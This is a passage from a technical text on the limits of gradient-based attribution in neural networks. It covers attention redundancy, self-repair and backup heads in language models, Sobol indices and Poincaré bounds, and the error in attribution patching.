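Let $z$ be the logit of interest, and let $g_k = \partial z / \partial s_k$ be its gradient with respect to the weight on position $k$. Raising the score $a_j$ does two things. It raises the weight on $j$ at a rate of $s_j(1 - s_j)$, and it lowers the weight on every other position $k$ at a rate of $s_j s_k$. The chain rule adds up the consequences:

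$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = g_j\, s_j (1 - s_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} g_k\, s_k s_j$$

The weights sum to one, so $1 - s_j$ equals the sum of all the other weights. Substituting that gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\, (g_j - g_k).$$

Raising the attention score for position $j$ shifts weight to it from the other positions. The head's output changes only if the value vector at $j$ differs from the weighted average of the value vectors at the other positions.

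Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the values are 1, 1 and 0, and $z$ is the weighted average, so that each $g_k$ is just the value at that position. The output is 1. For the score at the first position, the formula gives

$$0.5 \times \big[\,0.5 \times (1 - 1) + 0 \times (1 - 0)\,\big] = 0,$$

and the second position gets the same result by symmetry. Yet the gradients with respect to the two weights are both 1. If one removes the first score, the softmax shifts its weight to the second position, where the value is also 1, and the output stays put. If one removes both, the weight goes to the third position and the output drops to 0.

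A real softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weights are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the gradient for each of the first two scores is 0.0017. Removing one of them lowers the output by 0.003, but removing both lowers it by 0.997, about 150 times the sum of the separate effects. Edin and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient is small whenever all the positions with non-negligible weight make nearly equal contributions.

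The gradient vanishes because the gain at one position cancels the loss at the other. The attention weight is not saturated, since a weight of 0.5 responds to its score as strongly as it can.

The error also affects only the path through the attention weights. The gradient with respect to the value at the first position is that position's attention weight, 0.5, so its content still gets a score. The earlier components that produced the query and keys, and so made the head attend there, get too little credit.

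#### How often it happens

To find real cases, Edin and colleagues ranked attention weights by $s_j g_j$ and looked at every set of weights that included one from the top 1 percent. They counted a set if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the values of $g$ at those positions were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

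Those counts are hard to interpret on their own. Edin and colleagues chose the thresholds to get a manageable number of cases to plot, and their datasets range from tweets averaging 78 tokens to passages averaging 1,184, so the condition has far more chances to occur in some inputs than in others. The counts do show that the condition isn't unusual.

The ablations are more informative. In each case, the researchers removed the two features with the largest scores, first separately and then together. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model that was checking claims against documents, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. The results were similar for a larger Llama model, for Gemma and Qwen models, and for removing three features. When the researchers no longer required the contributions to be nearly equal, the added cases showed less compensation,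 as the formula predicts. The researchers selected these cases because they had duplicates, so the comparison confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure what share of a model's important scores it affects.

This partly supplies the example Mueller lacked. The duplicated positions are active at the same time and either one is enough, but they are positions within a head, and he was asking about whole components.

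### Raising the temperature

Edin and colleagues' repair changes the softmax only in the backward pass. A softmax can have a temperature $T$, a number that divides every score before exponentiation. Temperatures above 1 make the weights more even. The researchers run the model normally, then recompute the weights with $T = 2$ and use them in the gradient.

For the scores 5, 5 and 0, this raises the third weight from 0.003 to 0.039. The product $s_1 s_3$, which sets the size of the first score's gradient, rises from 0.0017 to 0.019, though the chain rule for a softmax with temperature 2 would also halve the result. The two duplicated positions still cancel each other, so the gradient grows only because the position with a different value has more weight. If that position's weight were exactly zero, as in the idealised example, no temperature would help.

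They describe the result as an approximation to changing several scores at once. It can't be the actual gradient of a joint change, since that would be the sum of the ordinary gradients and just as small. They say they found the method by trial, choosing what best matched the effects of joint ablation. In their plots, the adjusted gradients follow those effects more closely than ordinary gradients do. They chose the temperature of 2 using one model and two datasets, and very high temperatures made the explanations worse.

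Their method, which did well on benchmarks, makes three modifications. The temperature change is one of them, but it usually mattered less than the other two in their tests on input tokens. The second modification halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, to avoid counting that input twice. The third deals with normalisation, a source of compensation that has been known for longer.

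### Rescaling by normalisation layers

Each component of a language model adds its output to a running total, a vector called the residual stream. Before the model computes logits from the final total, a normalisation layer divides it by a factor proportional to its length. If removing a component shortens this vector, the layer divides by a smaller number, so the remaining components contribute more to the logits.

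Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much a model compensates when one attention head is disrupted. They defined a head's direct effect as the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text and recorded how far that logit fell. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found this compensation, called self-repair, in the later layers of models from several families.

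It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention head or neuron could have compensated. Normalisation was the only candidate left. If the factor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the factor by 2 percent, so that $S/S' \approx 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. This is less than half of the direct effect because the rescaling acts on the whole logit, not just the head's share of it.

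The factor usually shrinks. A head that helps predict the right token tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the total, so removing it shortens the vector. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the factor fell 91 percent of the time when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and every time when it was replaced with zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They call this a rough indication because self-repair varied enormously between tokens, and sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction.

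The same rescaling affects gradients. In the extreme case, two components write the same vector and nothing else contributes to the total. After normalisation, the total has the same length whether one component is present or both, so both gradients are zero and ablating either component alone has no effect. This is the same redundancy as in $\min(1, a+b)$. Edin and colleagues treat the normalisation factor as a constant during the backward pass, which in this example gives each component half of the output.

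How much rescaling matters seems to depend on the intervention. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models judging statements true or false, and found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. But they replaced a neuron's value with its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, which may not shorten the vector the way deletion does.

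### Backup heads

Other components can compensate too. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They found three attention heads, which they called name movers, that copy the right name to the output, and eight more that do so mainly when the name movers are missing.

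Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the backups take over from the name movers. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowers this margin only to 2.29, while the eight backups roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups cause the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

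Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption, which differs from overdetermination in that only one of the two causes is at work. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. A formula with this structure is

$$f = a + b \cdot \text{ReLU}(1 - 2a)$$

at $a = b = 1$. While $a$ is present the ReLU outputs zero and $b$ has no effect. If $a$ falls to zero, $b$ supplies the whole output. The gradient of $a$ is 1 here, so a saliency score would find it, whereas removing $a$ changes nothing. For the backup $b$, both the gradient and the effect of removal are zero. Mueller says that ordinary ablation would find the primary cause but miss the backup. That holds when the backup compensates only in part, as in GPT-2, and even there the name movers look far less important than they are.

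Gong and colleagues prove that analyzing the intact model more carefully does not solve this problem. They construct a backup and an irrelevant component with identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. Adding a feature $n$ that the formula above never uses would give another example. No score built from those three quantities can distinguish $b$ from $n$, but removing $a$ first makes the difference obvious.

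The method removes the name movers, then measures how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining head. It ranks a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the best attribution score from the intact model and 50 percent for chance. Freezing the normalisation factors raised the figure to 98 percent, so rescaling did not produce the result.

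A gradient-based score did almost as well as repeated ablation, at 93.8 percent, when the researchers computed it before and after removing the name movers and took the difference. The ordinary gradient falls short here largely because it describes the network while the backups are idle.

However, the method depends on knowing which heads to remove first. When it started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, it ranked the backups worse than chance. It has also worked less well beyond this example. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, its rankings agreed with independently measured compensation in eleven, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

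### Do backups switch on?

Some compensation that looks like backup occurs because a later component stops counteracting the one that was removed. Rushing and Nanda describe neurons that partly cancel what an earlier component wrote. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit and a later component N responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing P also removes N's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The network appears to have repaired 70 percent of the damage because N is no longer subtracting.

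This case matters for gradients because it isn't redundancy. The gradient correctly gives P a net effect of 0.3, and ablating P, alone or together with N, also gives 0.3. Only the direct effect, which ignores N, is 1.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most reported self-repair is of this type. They varied a neuron's signal in steps, rather than deleting the neuron, moving from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement. At each step, they measured how much 81 downstream components contributed. If a component switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. In 68 of the 81, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line, including at intermediate steps not used to fit the line. Of these 68, 52 opposed the original signal and 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven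 were counterweights.

If the network's response were simply linear, ordinary gradients would describe it fairly well, because a derivative measures a linear response. It probably isn't, since a linear system could not produce the extra joint damage that Gong and colleagues measured. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one kind of question, and they found that the response stopped being linear when they pushed the signal beyond its natural range, as deletion can easily do.

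*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both processes in a single model, Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads were removed one at a time, the backup heads responded more strongly and the suppression of copied tokens faded almost to nothing. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads didn't reproduce this stronger response, so the trigger must reach the backup heads at least partly by another route.

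### Should a replaceable component count as important?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for" if the network compensates perfectly for its loss. They don't settle the question.

An experiment on small transformers shows how much a component's measured importance can depend on whether it is removed alone or with others. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained the transformers to sort lists of numbers and compared the gradient ranking of their components with the effects of ablation. Removing some components with large gradients individually lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Ye calls these components "gradient bloats" and says that gradients overstate their importance. Removing them together reduced it by 43.8 points, with losses ranging from 10 to 73 points across ten training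 runs. (Ye's headline ratio of 14 overstates the interaction because it compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component, not with the sum of the individual losses.) Judged by joint removal, these components were important and their high gradient ranking was correct. Ye used gradients of the error with respect to each component's weights, not the sensitivities discussed so far. This may be why the gradients stayed large despite redundancy, which flattens the gradients in $\min(1, a+b)$.

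Rushing and Nanda think the practical harm to circuit research is limited. A circuit study only has to decide which components belong to the circuit, and the important ones tend to stay above the cut-off because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and self-repair is usually incomplete. But they add that self-repair can be complete on narrow sets of inputs, which circuit studies typically use. Mueller is less willing to accept missing some components, since they may share something that a researcher would want to know about.

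According to Edin and colleagues, the right measure depends on the causal question. It is the joint effect if the change being considered would affect several interacting attention scores, and the individual effect if it would affect only one.

This seems right, and it applies beyond attention too. Suppose a lender's model receives both an applicant's age and year of birth, and can use either one to penalise older people. To find out whether the age column can go, an engineer should remove that column alone, and will correctly learn that the predictions don't change. But an auditor testing whether the model discriminates by age has to change both columns, because nobody can be ten years younger and keep the same year of birth. The auditor knows that these two features belong together. Such groups are much harder to identify inside a deep network, because the number of paths from an early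 component to the later attention scores grows exponentially with depth. Edin and colleagues therefore assumed that every change affects all the interacting scores, which they themselves call naive.

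## Features with separated values, and when averaging gradients helps

A feature's effect may have levelled off in one photograph but still be steep in another, so averaging the gradient over every case in a dataset can reveal effects that the gradient at a single case misses. This approach has a mathematical guarantee for some kinds of data, but in others a feature can determine every output in the dataset and still have a gradient of zero at every data point.

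### Two scores for a whole dataset

Engineers who run expensive simulations have a similar problem. A model of a flood may have many uncertain inputs, and they want to find the ones they can safely ignore. Their usual yardstick is the total Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For features that vary independently, it is

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \text{all features except } x_i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

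The numerator is the variance of the output when $x_i$ varies over its usual values and every other feature is fixed, averaged over many settings of the other features. The index ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the output's variance that involves $x_i$, alone or in combination with other features.

In *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018) reach the same index by splitting $f$ into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on. The index adds up the variances of all the terms that include $x_i$. A pair's term counts towards both features, so the indices can total more than 1. In the earlier example, where the outcome is 1 when two coins differ, each coin has an index of 1.

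To estimate the index, one can shuffle column $i$ among the cases and rerun the model. The average squared change in the output is then $2\,S_i^T\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$. Permutation importance, a popular score in machine learning, uses the same shuffle but measures how much the model's error rises.

Computing these indices takes many runs of the network. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) used up to 65,536 points for a small diabetes network with eight inputs, and they consider the method practically impossible for large image networks. The indices did find useful features. A network retrained on only the top four (glucose, body mass index, age and insulin) reached about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 82.5 percent for the original network and about 69 percent for one retrained on the other four.

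The gradient-based alternative is the average squared derivative,

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling, and one backward pass per case supplies the derivatives for every feature at once. (The same numbers form the diagonal of the average gradient outer product, a matrix that some researchers use to describe what a network has learned.)

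### The Poincaré bound

For independent features, an inequality connects the two scores:

$$S_i^T \le \frac{C_i\,\nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The constant $C_i$ depends on the distribution of feature $i$, not on the network. If the right-hand side is below, say, 5 percent, an engineer can drop the feature without computing its index.

With a single feature, a smooth function $g$ can't take different values at two points unless it slopes somewhere in between. If the data fill the range, some data points lie on that slope, where the derivative is non-zero. The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of $g$ by its mean squared derivative, $\mathrm{Var}(g) \le C\,\mathbb{E}[g'^2]$, where $C$ depends on the feature's distribution. With several features, the inequality applies to the function of $x_i$ that remains when all the others are fixed. Averaging both sides over the other features gives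 the numerator of the Sobol index on the left and $C_i \nu_i$ on the right. The features must be independent so that $x_i$ has the same distribution, and therefore the same constant, whatever values the others take.

For a feature spread evenly from 0 to 1, $C$ is $1/\pi^2$, or about 0.101. For $f = x$, the average squared derivative is 1 and the variance is 1/12, so the bound is $12/\pi^2 \approx 1.22$, while the true index is 1. The bound is 22 percent too high because, for this distribution, it is exact for half a wave, $\cos(\pi x)$, and not for a straight line. For a normally distributed feature, $C$ equals the feature's variance, and the bound is exact for a straight line.

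An index can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.22 gives no information about $x$. The inequality is useful only when the bound is small, which proves that the feature hardly matters. A faint but rapid ripple in $f$ has steep slopes, so the bound can be large even when the feature hardly matters.

Averaging can deal with both saturation and redundancy in this way. The function $\min(1, a+b)$ has two zero gradients at $a = b = 1$. If $a$ and $b$ instead vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their sum is below 1 in half the cases. Both gradients are 1 in those cases, so each feature has an average squared derivative of 0.5. The output's variance is 1/18, which gives a bound of 0.91 for each feature, compared with a true index of 0.6. Screening features by this bound would therefore keep both.

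### A gap in the data

Suppose instead that $x$ is spread evenly over two ranges, 0 to 0.1 and 0.9 to 1. Let $f$ be 0 up to $x = 0.4$, rise linearly to 1 at $x = 0.6$, and stay at 1 after that.

Half the cases have an output of 0 and half have an output of 1, so the variance is 0.25. Because $x$ is the only feature, its index is 1. But the output rises only where there are no data, so the gradient is 0 at every data point and the average squared derivative is 0. The inequality would then require $1 \le C \times 0 / 0.25$, which no finite $C$ can satisfy. Roustant and colleagues use a nearly identical example to show that some distributions have no Poincaré constant.

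Every gradient is zero in both ranges, so collecting more data from them or replacing the average with the maximum wouldn't help. Shuffling the feature's values shows that the model uses it, because half of the outputs change by 1.

The same problem arises when the function is only nearly flat over the clusters. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-20(x-0.5)})$ rises through the same gap and has some slope everywhere, but its average squared derivative over the two clusters is only about 0.00001. Using the constant for evenly spread data would give a bound of about 0.000005 for a feature whose index is 1. Differentiating the logit would solve the problem here, as it does for other saturated outputs, but not in a hidden layer.

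If 1 percent of the cases are spread evenly across the gap from 0.1 to 0.9, $C$ is still at least about forty times its value for evenly spread data. A quarter of these cases lie on the slope, where the gradient of the straight-line version is 5, so the average squared derivative is $0.0025 \times 25 \approx 0.06$. The index is still 1 and the variance is still about 0.25, so $C$ must be at least about 4. A function that climbs gradually across the whole gap raises this lower bound to about 16.

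Roustant and colleagues describe Benjamin Muckenhoupt's test, which also gives an upper bound on $C$. For each point above the median, the test multiplies the share of data beyond that point by the integral of 1/density from the median to the point. It does the mirror image of this for points below the median. $C$ is at most four times the largest product. An empty stretch makes the integral infinite, so no finite $C$ exists. With 1 percent of the data in the gap, the largest product is about 15.8 and $C$ is at most 63. With 0.1 percent, these figures are about ten times as large.

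A random sample can also miss the slope. Only 1 case in 400 lies on it, so a sample of 100 has a 78 percent chance of including no cases from the slope. The estimated average gradient is then exactly zero, even though the true average isn't.

One possible remedy is to multiply each squared derivative by a weight that depends on the feature's value, as in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024). This gives a usable bound for some distributions that have no ordinary Poincaré constant, such as those with very long tails. It doesn't help in the two-cluster example, because the derivatives being weighted are all zero. Another remedy is to compute gradients at points spread evenly from 0 to 1, including the gap. This does reveal the slope, but at inputs where the network was never tested on data. The paths used by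 integrated gradients can cross such regions too.

Features in ordinary datasets can have gaps between their values. Miao and Matveev print the records of five patients from their diabetes dataset. Three have an insulin reading of 0, and the other two have readings of 94 and 168. The zeros almost certainly mark missing measurements, so one cluster of patients sits at zero and another well above it. A network can learn to treat the two groups differently even if its gradient with respect to insulin is small in both.

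### Binary columns, words and decision trees

A binary column is the two-cluster example with each cluster shrunk to a point. Suppose a column is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, and three networks compute $x$, $x^2$ and $3x^2 - 2x^3$ from it. All three return 0 for non-smokers and 1 for smokers, so their outputs match on any dataset. Their gradients for a smoker are 1, 2 and 0, because the gradient depends on how each network behaves between 0 and 1, where no inputs can occur.

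*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), which extracts medical rules from patient tables, describes gradient scores as undefined for categorical inputs and relies on attention weights for those columns. Software will still return a derivative for any column that enters the network as a number, but for a categorical column the derivative doesn't correspond to a change that any patient could undergo.

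When a feature has separated values, the obvious substitute for a gradient is to switch the value and measure how the prediction changes. Mason and Fei (2025), in *Novel Knockoff Generation and Importance Measures with Heterogeneous Data via Conditional Residuals*, average absolute derivatives over a dataset, but for categorical columns they use the difference in prediction between categories. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small test models with known answers, takes a similar approach. In one model, a binary feature selects the weight on a continuous feature, and the correct scores come from resetting features to a baseline of zero.

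For an independent binary feature, the difference does better than a bound. If a share $q$ of the cases have $x_i = 1$, then

$$S_i^T = \frac{q(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{x_i=1} - f_{x_i=0})^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

which is an equality. With more than two categories, one adds up the same kind of term for every pair, using the two categories' shares in place of $q$ and $1-q$. The price is at least one extra run per feature for every case, where a gradient would cover all the features in a single backward pass.

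Words are a more extreme case. In a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the token vector at each position is one of 100,000 isolated points in a space that may have thousands of dimensions. The slope at the vector for "not" may not indicate what would happen if another word replaced it. Values deeper in the model depend on all the preceding text, so they can fill a range more evenly. But an attention head that either attends to a position or ignores it still produces separated values.

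Gradients can miss a feature's effect in a decision tree even when the data have no gap. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a glucose reading is above 127, and returns a fixed number for each set of results. Its output is therefore piecewise constant, and its gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. With $x$ spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a single threshold at 0.5, the average squared derivative is 0 but the index is 1. A random forest averages many trees, so it is also flat between thresholds. The Poincaré inequality doesn't cover such functions, because it requires that integrating the derivative of $f$ recover every change in $f$.

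A network that closely imitates a tree poses a different problem, because its average squared derivative is hard to estimate from a sample. If its output rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, the slope there is 1,000 and the average squared derivative is also 1,000, so the bound holds by a wide margin. But a random sample of 100 cases has a 90 percent chance of missing the rise, so the estimate is usually zero and occasionally 10,000 or more. Noise causes related problems. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) reports that derivative-based measures identified influential inputs less reliably than its own measure when the function was noisy or highly variable.

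Gradient rankings can be very misleading in this setting. *Interpretable Dual-Stream Learning for Local Wind Hazard Prediction in Vulnerable Communities* (Nishu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a random forest with a language model to predict whether a wind event is high-risk. Wind speed had the largest gradient, but removing it changed the model's confidence by 0.00, while removing wind direction lowered it by 0.76. Nishu and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to small changes in wind speed and can compensate when the reading is missing. However, all of their gradients are smaller than $10^{-30}$, which is effectively zero, so their order probably means nothing. The large effect of wind direction, despite its near-zero gradient, is the more useful finding.

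Averaging gradients limits what they can miss only if the function has no jumps and the data fill the space between a feature's values. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes these conditions as assumptions about smoothness and distribution. Temperatures and pixel brightnesses often come close enough to meeting them. With categories, words and clustered measurements, a feature can have a small average gradient and still affect the output.

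### Features that depend on one another

The bound also assumed independence, which real features seldom have. Without it, a gap can be invisible in every single column.

A set of hospital records might cover visits between 1950 and 2020 by patients who were either 5 to 10 or 65 to 70 years old. The visit years fill their range, and the birth years run from 1880 to 2015 without a break. A network could calculate age as the visit year minus the birth year, then compute a risk score that is 0 up to age 30, rises to 1 by age 50 and stays level after that. These two columns entirely determine the score, yet its gradient with respect to each is 0 in every record. The gap is in the difference between the columns, so a histogram of either one would not show it. The proof of the bound fails at the step that fixes the other features, because the birth years for any given visit year fall into two clusters.

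*On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) handles dependence by grouping features into blocks that are independent of one another. A multi-feature version of the inequality then bounds each block's index as a whole, without dividing it among the block's features. Heredia tested this on a flood model with eight inputs, six of them in moderately dependent pairs such as the river's length and width. Each estimate of the bounds used only 80 sampled points, compared with 40,000 for the reference values of the Sobol indices. When the dependence followed the pattern of a normal distribution, the bounds were very accurate, except the one for the effect of dyke height on maintenance costs. However, the inputs in this test had no gaps in their values. In the hospital example, the two years form a block that has no finite constant either.

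Dependence also changes what the index measures. If one column is an exact copy of another, fixing either one also fixes the other, so this redundancy in the data gives both an index of 0 by the formula above. Shuffling one of the columns breaks this link and can give a copied feature a non-zero score, but it does so by creating combinations that never occur. In the hospital records, these would include patients who visited before they were born. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) found that such shuffling inflated the scores of the property-tax rate and access to highways in a dataset of Boston house prices, though the distortion was small for a neural network and a random forest.

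### Gradient and permutation rankings compared

Different scoring methods often disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. They consider some of this disagreement natural because the methods measure different things, but it is still a problem for someone who wants to replace a ranking that takes a lot of compute with a gradient ranking that takes little.

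*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* trained classifiers to recognise properties of three-dimensional spaces from long sequences of integers. It then trained a second network to predict each classifier's logits from ten features that mathematicians understand, and ranked those features by their role in the second network, using both gradient saliency and permutation importance. Across six tasks, the two methods' top threes shared 11 of 18 places, compared with about 5 expected by chance. With a different encoding of the sequences, they shared 12. The second network fitted the logits much better with that encoding, so poor fit doesn't explain the remaining disagreement.

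In one task, the classifier had to pick out spaces for which the determinant of a certain matrix is 1 or −1. The determinant ranked first by saliency, with an average rank of 1.5 over repeated training runs, but behind three statistics of the matrix's eigenvalues by permutation importance. The network may need a steep slope to separate determinants of 1 and 2, which are close together on a scale that runs into the hundreds. This could give the determinant a large gradient even though its values are always whole numbers. Permutation importance may underrate the determinant, because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues and shuffling it leaves related information in the other columns. It isn't clear which ranking is closer to the truth. The saliency score also weighted each hidden unit's gradient by the unit's activity, so it wasn't a pure measure of sensitivity.

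Ye's experiment with small transformers compared gradient scores with removal scores for the 20 attention heads and neuron layers of each network, averaging the gradients over 50 batches of data. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.72 for networks that reversed lists. For networks that sorted lists, it averaged 0.27 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 over ten training runs. Removing components by setting their output to zero, instead of to its average, raised the correlation for sorting only to 0.34.

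Part of the mismatch seems to come from depth. In the sorting networks, gradients for attention heads in the last of the four layers were less than a third as large as those in the second, so ranking heads by gradient size partly ranks them by layer. Because Ye differentiated with respect to the weights, the Poincaré bound wouldn't apply even if the data had no gaps.

Ye also picked out components that ranked much higher by removal than by gradient. In the list-reversing networks, removing the top two of these lowered accuracy by 36 points on average, compared with 10 points for the top two that ranked much higher by gradient than by removal. A large gap was likely because Ye used the removal scores to select the components. The result is still a practical warning for engineers who shrink networks, because they often delete the parts with the smallest gradients first.

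## How far gradient estimates miss in language models

Gradient and permutation rankings measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Language models allow a more direct test, in which a researcher makes one specific change to a component, measures the effect on the output, and compares it with the effect the gradient predicted for that change.

### Measuring a change and predicting it

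The measurement, activation patching, starts from two similar texts. In *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), one text names Barcelona and then asks for its country, and the other does the same for Beijing. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the value of every component. The researcher then runs the model on the Barcelona text again with one component set to its value from the Beijing text. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, that component carried information that distinguishes the two cities.

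Let $a$ be the component's value on the first text and $a' = a + \delta$ its value on the second. Let $M$ be some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, as a function of that component alone. Activation patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a faster substitute, predicts the same quantity from the gradient on the first text:

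$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

This is the first-order approximation again. If the replacement value is zero, $\hat\Delta$ is gradient times input with the sign reversed. Both formulas describe the same change to the same component, so any gap between them comes from treating the rest of the network as linear, not from a different baseline or a different idea of importance.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component at every position. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to test when Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, processes a text of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

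In an early study from 2023, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy reported an $R^2$ of 0.27 between gradient estimates and measured effects, so the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. But they also found that attribution patching, which uses these estimates, located known circuits better than an automated search that tested connections by running the model.

### Saturated attention

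Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions with scores of 6 and 0. The softmax over two scores is a sigmoid of their difference, so the first position has a weight of 0.998. Patching its key lowers its score to −2, and its weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at a score of 6 is only $0.9975 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.0025$, so the gradient estimate of this change is $-8 \times 0.0025 = -0.02$, about 45 times too small.

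The error depends on where the change starts:

| Score before | Score after | True change in weight | Change the gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| −2 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The first two rows use the same pair of texts with their roles swapped, and the gradient estimate is poor in one direction and good in the other. In the third row, the estimate is four times the actual change, and larger than any possible change in an attention weight.

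Overestimates like this usually do little harm. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the components by gradient and then actually patching them from the top down, which exposes any that were ranked too high. An underestimate is worse because it puts an important component so far down the list that nobody tests it. When they compared the gradient ranking with the ranking from actual patching for Pythia-12B on the city example, they found many such components among the keys and queries. Patching many of these changed the attention weights a lot, as saturation would predict.

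Their correction computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. If a position has weight $s$ and its score changes by $d$, its new weight is

$$\frac{s\,e^{d}}{1 - s + s\,e^{d}},$$

which gives 0.119 in the example. One then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. Doing this for every key and query in the model takes less computation than two forward passes, and on the city example it accounted for most of the improvement. (EAP-GP, a circuit-finding method from 2025, handles saturation by averaging gradients along a path chosen to avoid flat regions.)

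The correction doesn't help with duplicate positions, and it shouldn't, because a small estimate correctly predicts the result of activation patching there.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through its effect on later layers. The gradient adds the two effects. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If curvature makes the gradient overstate the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true total.

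Kramár and colleagues deal with this by breaking up the sum. Their method, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divides by $L - 1$, since blocking a component's own layer always makes its estimate zero.

Suppose a network has four layers, the component above is in the first, and its whole indirect effect passes through the third. Blocking the first layer gives an estimate of 0, blocking the third gives the direct effect of 1.00, and blocking either of the others gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is $1.02/3 = 0.34$. This is more than three times the true effect, so GradDrop isn't a better measurement. But 0.34 ranks the component high enough for someone to patch it, which 0.01 might not.

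The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is suggestive but limited. Kramár and colleagues took the three worst-missed neurons that GradDrop recovered on the city example and divided each one's direct effect by its total effect. For two of them the ratios were 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there was between indirect routes. Cancellation also varied from text to text, and GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs of texts.

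The two corrections together make up AtP\*. Even the uncorrected method found the most influential components in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters with less computation than any of the alternatives tested, which included patching random groups of components and comparing the averages. It was only somewhat less effective on pairs of unrelated texts than on matched pairs. To check for influential components that the ranking missed, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the components below the cut-off. The results give an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any single component below it.

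### The size of the error

A more general account comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They don't look for particular failures but split the whole error into two parts:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

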